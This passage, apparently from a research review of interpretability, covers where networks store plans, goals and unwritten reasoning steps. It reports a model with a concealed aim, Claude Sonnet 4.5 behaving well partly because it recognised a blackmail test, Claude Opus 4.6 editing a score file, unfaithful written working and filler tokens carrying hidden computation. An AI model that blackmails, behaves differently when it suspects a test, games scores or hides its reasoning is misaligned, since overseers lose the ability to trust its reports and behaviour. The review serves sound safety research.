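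A probe could also identify the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. These results are good evidence that Leela's choice depends on a future move, but they don't show that a single head is solely responsible for the look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, and the important heads varied with the type of puzzle. For some types, patching single heads had no strong effect.

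Even a correctly located plan may not determine the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a version of the logit lens to Leela and found puzzles where a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. In 8,648 such puzzles, patching and probing showed that the look-ahead still worked much as usual. The final layers had replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one. In 63.4% of cases, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the change came mainly from the final MLP block.

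After Sandmann and colleagues steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Someone who had located only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in every puzzle in the set.

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets, and a bad push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

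Probes that read only the agent's activations at one square did almost as well as probes that also read the neighbouring squares, and both did far better than probes given the visible board. The agent therefore stores each step of the plan at the square where the step will happen. All three layers held the plan about equally well. Bush and colleagues could make the agent form and carry out a different plan by changing these representations. This intervention comes closest to the ideal test of goal-directedness, because it changes the plan while the board stays the same.

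*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how such a network builds its plan. The network stores several numbers, called channels, at every square, and particular channels each represent pushing a box in one direction. The network's weights extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it.

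### Does a goal have a location?

The model with a concealed aim is the best evidence that a goal can be represented compactly. The same few features contributed to its verses, legal advice and recipes, combining each time with features for the topic. A shared representation would also explain why the model acted on biases that training had never rewarded.

Other results suggest that a disposition is spread over many components. The chocolate habit operated largely outside the bias features. The two heads that carried rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contributed little to question answering in Maar and colleagues' tests, where a different head seemed important. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks. Leela's preference for safe moves also looks spread out, since steering against it helped at every layer for three of the four safety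 measures tested. But a change at an early layer carries through to later ones, so this doesn't show that every layer contributes to the preference.

Researchers may also fail to find a compact plan because their tools can't detect it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) could look for planning sites in rhymes but not in code or cooking, because the available transcoders had no distinct features for those two subjects. The models might still plan in them.

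Most of these studies located the contents of a plan, such as a rhyme word or the next push, and not the goal the plan serves. Nobody has found where Leela represents winning, if it does so at all. Comparing two prompts can reveal a plan's contents because they change from one input to the next, but a lasting goal may be the same in both prompts. The bias feature was active in all 100 chats, so patching between two of those chats would probably have missed it, as would subtracting one flow map from another. Lindsey and colleagues could see that it belonged to the assistant role because they also tested the questions outside the chat format. To find a goal that is active in every kind of text, researchers might have to compare the model with an earlier version, from before the training that produced the goal.

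## Locating reasoning that is not written down

An intermediate step of reasoning changes with the question, unlike a lasting goal, which may be the same in every prompt. Researchers can therefore look for the step by comparing prompts, if they know what it should be.

### Two-step questions answered in one pass

A model can complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" by identifying the performer as John Lennon and then recalling that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity. His name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so finding it in the activations suggests that the model took both steps.

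A correct answer doesn't by itself show that a model worked through the intermediate step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If the training text often mentions Johansson together with the United States, a model could answer correctly without recalling the year.

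*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) excluded questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model could still answer with part of the wording missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". It then used Patchscopes, a readout that copies a residual vector into a placeholder in another prompt. That prompt lists names with short descriptions, so the model goes on to describe whatever the vector represents. When models answered correctly, Patchscopes revealed the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) at the end of "the performer of Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer at layer 13.5.

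Biran and colleagues concluded that models take the steps in order and sometimes begin the second too late. To test this, they moved a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to finish in. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This figure is generous because it counts the best choice for each question after the fact. Another early study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". It found strong evidence for the first step, recalling the singer, but only moderate evidence for the second, using the singer to find the mother.

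The step-by-step account still fits two-step questions but not longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. On average, for four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity became readable at its own position at layer 5.6. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention heads select among them. The early answer could also be a guess based on words in the question. Either way, the order in which concepts appear across layers does not reliably show the order of the reasoning.

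A bridge entity can also be present in a form that the next step can't use. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers took a model's vector for an entity from a single-fact prompt and inserted it at layer 5 while the model processed a two-step question. By repeating this throughout training, they linked success on new two-step questions to how similarly the model represented an entity in different contexts.

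### Silent steps and unspoken assessments

The Jacobian lens experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" gave causal evidence for an unstated step. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether such results depended on using the lens to find the concept. As in their sports test, they built concept vectors without the lens and split each into a J-lens part and a remainder. Across 90 two-step prompts, swapping the J-lens part produced the intended answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from altering the J-lens part in later layers, swapping the remainder succeeded only 6% of the time.

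The lens can also follow a calculation with more than one step. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49. With layers numbered so that the last is 100, the intermediate value 21 ranked first in the readout at around layer 71. 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the calculation depended on the same depths.

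A model can silently do a calculation unrelated to the text it is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readout showed "nine" at earlier layers and "seven" at later ones.

They then tested how much the model relies on such content by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words it was about to output. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions. On grade-school mathematics, the ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Writing down a step seems to replace some of the internal storage, so a search of the layers may find less when the model writes out its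 reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens in safety tests. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to emails, which reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the readout included "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for words that marked the scenario as artificial had two effects:

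- The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%.
- Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

Recognizing the test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, although it still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered runs. The model usually wrote down later that it was being tested, so this recognition was not entirely hidden. The lens made it possible to detect the recognition earlier and to intervene.

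The other audits provide weaker evidence. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system being scored, the readout included "manipulation". Without an intervention, it is unclear whether that representation contributed to the edit or only described it. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass these representations.

### Computation across filler tokens

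A model can also use meaningless text as space for reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes experiments that inserted filler, such as dots or "1 2 3 4 5", between a question and the model's answer. The researchers tested two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without letting them write any reasoning.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
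|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another to it | 54%, 72% | not reported |
| Recall two numbers, such as atomic numbers, and add them | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Recall a name in two steps and give one of its letters | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

An attention map suggested that information from the question reached the answer through the filler. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position gave 15.8% of its attention to the question when there was no filler, but only 3% to 4% when there was. With filler present, the answer position gave it up to 18% of its attention, and the filler positions attended to the question.

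When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers, the logit lens could read the first number in the early filler tokens and the second in later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had failed at the addition, not the recall.

To test whether the answer depended on this content, Brauer and colleagues replaced the keys and values at the filler positions, which later tokens access through attention, with those from a question with a different recalled number. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, but it became the output only 13% of the time. The filler therefore carries relevant information but isn't the only influence on the answer.

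A more precise transplant tested specific filler positions on questions with two recalled numbers. Replacing all the filler moved the other question's answer up by 70 places. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was most often readable moved it up by 65, while replacing the other 41 moved it by 12. This is one of the closest matches between a readout and an intervention, and it locates an unstated step at particular tokens.

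Brauer and colleagues also tried to decode the hidden values without knowing them in advance:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average score across examples, to remove tokens that always score highly.
3. Add up the remaining scores and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Ask another language model what the first model was reasoning about, without showing it the question.

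On questions answered correctly, the best judge model had the right values among its top two guesses in 82% to 94% of cases. Without a judge, the values were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases. For DeepSeek V3's two-number additions, removing every token except numbers lowered the judge's success from 82% to 36%, so it relied on related words such as the names of elements. A single word or number can express the intermediate values in these tasks. Brauer and colleagues note that an intention to deceive would be harder to read.

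In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) mainly measured accuracy. They gave 13 models multiplication, arithmetic and variable-counting problems with 17 kinds of filler, including lists of animals and Fibonacci numbers. Filler improved many models' accuracy, by up to 13 percentage points, and the best kind varied with the model, task and number of worked examples in the prompt. Filler also let Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint without losing accuracy on its main task.

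But better accuracy doesn't prove that the model worked on the question at the filler positions. On multiplication without worked examples, filler still helped Qwen3-235B when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text. The model couldn't have worked on the question at those positions, so the researchers suggest that the filler changed how the model distributed its attention or kept track of positions. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) recommends separating the effects of the written text, the internal states and the extra computation, any of which could cause such gains. The transplants by Brauer and colleagues come closer to separating these effects than accuracy comparisons can.

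Animal names used as filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables more than Fibonacci numbers did. Baherwani and colleagues also patched activations from the animal-name runs into the Fibonacci runs, and patching layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference. This is weak evidence about where the computation happens, because replacing every filler vector near the input is almost the same as replacing the words. Patching a single position was not enough, so the benefit seems to depend on many filler tokens together.

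### When the written working is not the route

Written reasoning can describe a calculation that the model didn't perform. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to check written working by Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote out the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. When it needed cos(23423), it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. A calculation could still have happened in parts of the model that the graph didn't capture.

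In the third case, the problem required Haiku to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested the final answer was 4. Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made Haiku less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku wrote working that led to the new number, but in the square root problem, changing the suggestion didn't change its answer.

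This is good evidence that the suggestion determined the working. Like other attribution graphs, this one doesn't show why Haiku attended to the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear idea of what they would find, whereas an auditor examining an unfamiliar response would not.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, tested a subtler influence by asking two small models whether the author of a story was in the wrong, sometimes adding that the user thought so. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% in a DeepSeek model. The suggestion came up in only 4 of 500 sampled responses from the Gemma model and 113 of 500 from the DeepSeek model.

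Because reasoning varies from sample to sample, they kept each response fixed and measured how the suggestion changed the probability of every token. They then trained a small network to reproduce those changes by editing the residual stream at one layer. Attribution scores for the edits at different tokens had a median rank correlation with the effects of removing those edits of 0.58 in Gemma and 0.68 in DeepSeek.

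The highest scores were often at the question and at whitespace or punctuation in the response, rather than at words that seemed important to the argument. Patching the original models at these tokens reproduced 16.2% of the suggestion's effect in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, several times more than patching random tokens. Li, Ma and colleagues had found no compact mechanism for the effect of hints. This result is only a partial exception, because more than 80% of the suggestion's effect remains unexplained.

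### Long responses and the last token

Most information-flow maps trace a single prediction, which is especially limiting in long responses. Suppose a model works through a problem for several thousand tokens, writes "so there are 19 digits", and then gives 19 as its final answer. A map traced from the final answer may correctly show a head copying "19" from that sentence without showing how the model arrived at 19.

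The trace can also stop too soon because the model's own text is fed back to it as input. The earlier "19" looks like a starting point on the map, although the model generated it using activations at the tokens before it. To continue, researchers have to start a new trace from the prediction that produced "19" and do the same for each earlier result.

Like FlashTrace, several other methods try to follow influence through these intermediate tokens. FlowTracer, introduced in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), filters attention into multi-step routes that lead to the answer. It needs an answer at a known place in the text, and its developers expect noisier maps for very long responses. The method in *DeltaTrace* (2026) attributes the score of the whole response, including the reasoning, and can show whether a piece of text supported or opposed the response. On Qwen3.5-9B, it did better than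 FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure and on 12 by another. These methods mainly show which text mattered, so locating the heads or layers involved takes further work.

A model's decision sometimes comes before any of its written reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict from a model's activations whether it would use a tool, before it had written any reasoning tokens. Steering those activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

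In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large models and found that probes could often read the final answer long before the text revealed it, especially on easy recall questions. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to work out more of the answer as they wrote. A search for the decisive computation should therefore include the end of the prompt, particularly when the question is easy.

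### Thought anchors

Another way to find the right place in a long response is to ignore the layers at first and test whole sentences. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 responses to hard mathematics problems by R1-Distill Qwen-14B, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence S, they let the model finish the response 100 times from just after S and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they kept the runs that replaced S with a sentence of different meaning, and calculated

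importance of S = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S)

where D is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers. The sentences with the most influence, which they call thought anchors, were usually those that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

A simpler test gave a different result. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, sentences containing calculations changed the answer most. But an earlier plan may have made those calculations almost inevitable. Resampling counts the effects of later steps that follow from a plan as part of the plan's influence, whereas forcing an answer attributes them to the sentence where the result appears.

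Bogdan and colleagues also mapped attention by averaging each head's weights between pairs of sentences. Some heads, mostly in later layers, concentrated on a few earlier sentences, and removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. The sentences these heads focused on also tended to influence later sentences more, as measured by resampling, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22.

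Blocking all attention to a sentence, a causal test, agreed with resampling about as weakly (0.20). The agreement rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of this disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects while resampling includes everything that follows. Even so, the attention map agrees too weakly with resampling to replace it.

The two kinds of method are most useful together. Resampling can find the sentence where an answer changes, and a layer-level map can then trace how the model predicted that sentence instead of the final answer. Merrill and Srivastava used a similar order to study deception, finding the decisive sentence before ranking attention heads.

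Resampling also misses some computation, because it detects only differences in the text. If a model always writes the same sentence at some point, resampling produces no alternative to compare it with. The dots in the filler experiments are an extreme case, since the text is identical in every run while the activations at the dots differ from question to question. Researchers can find that computation only by examining those activations.
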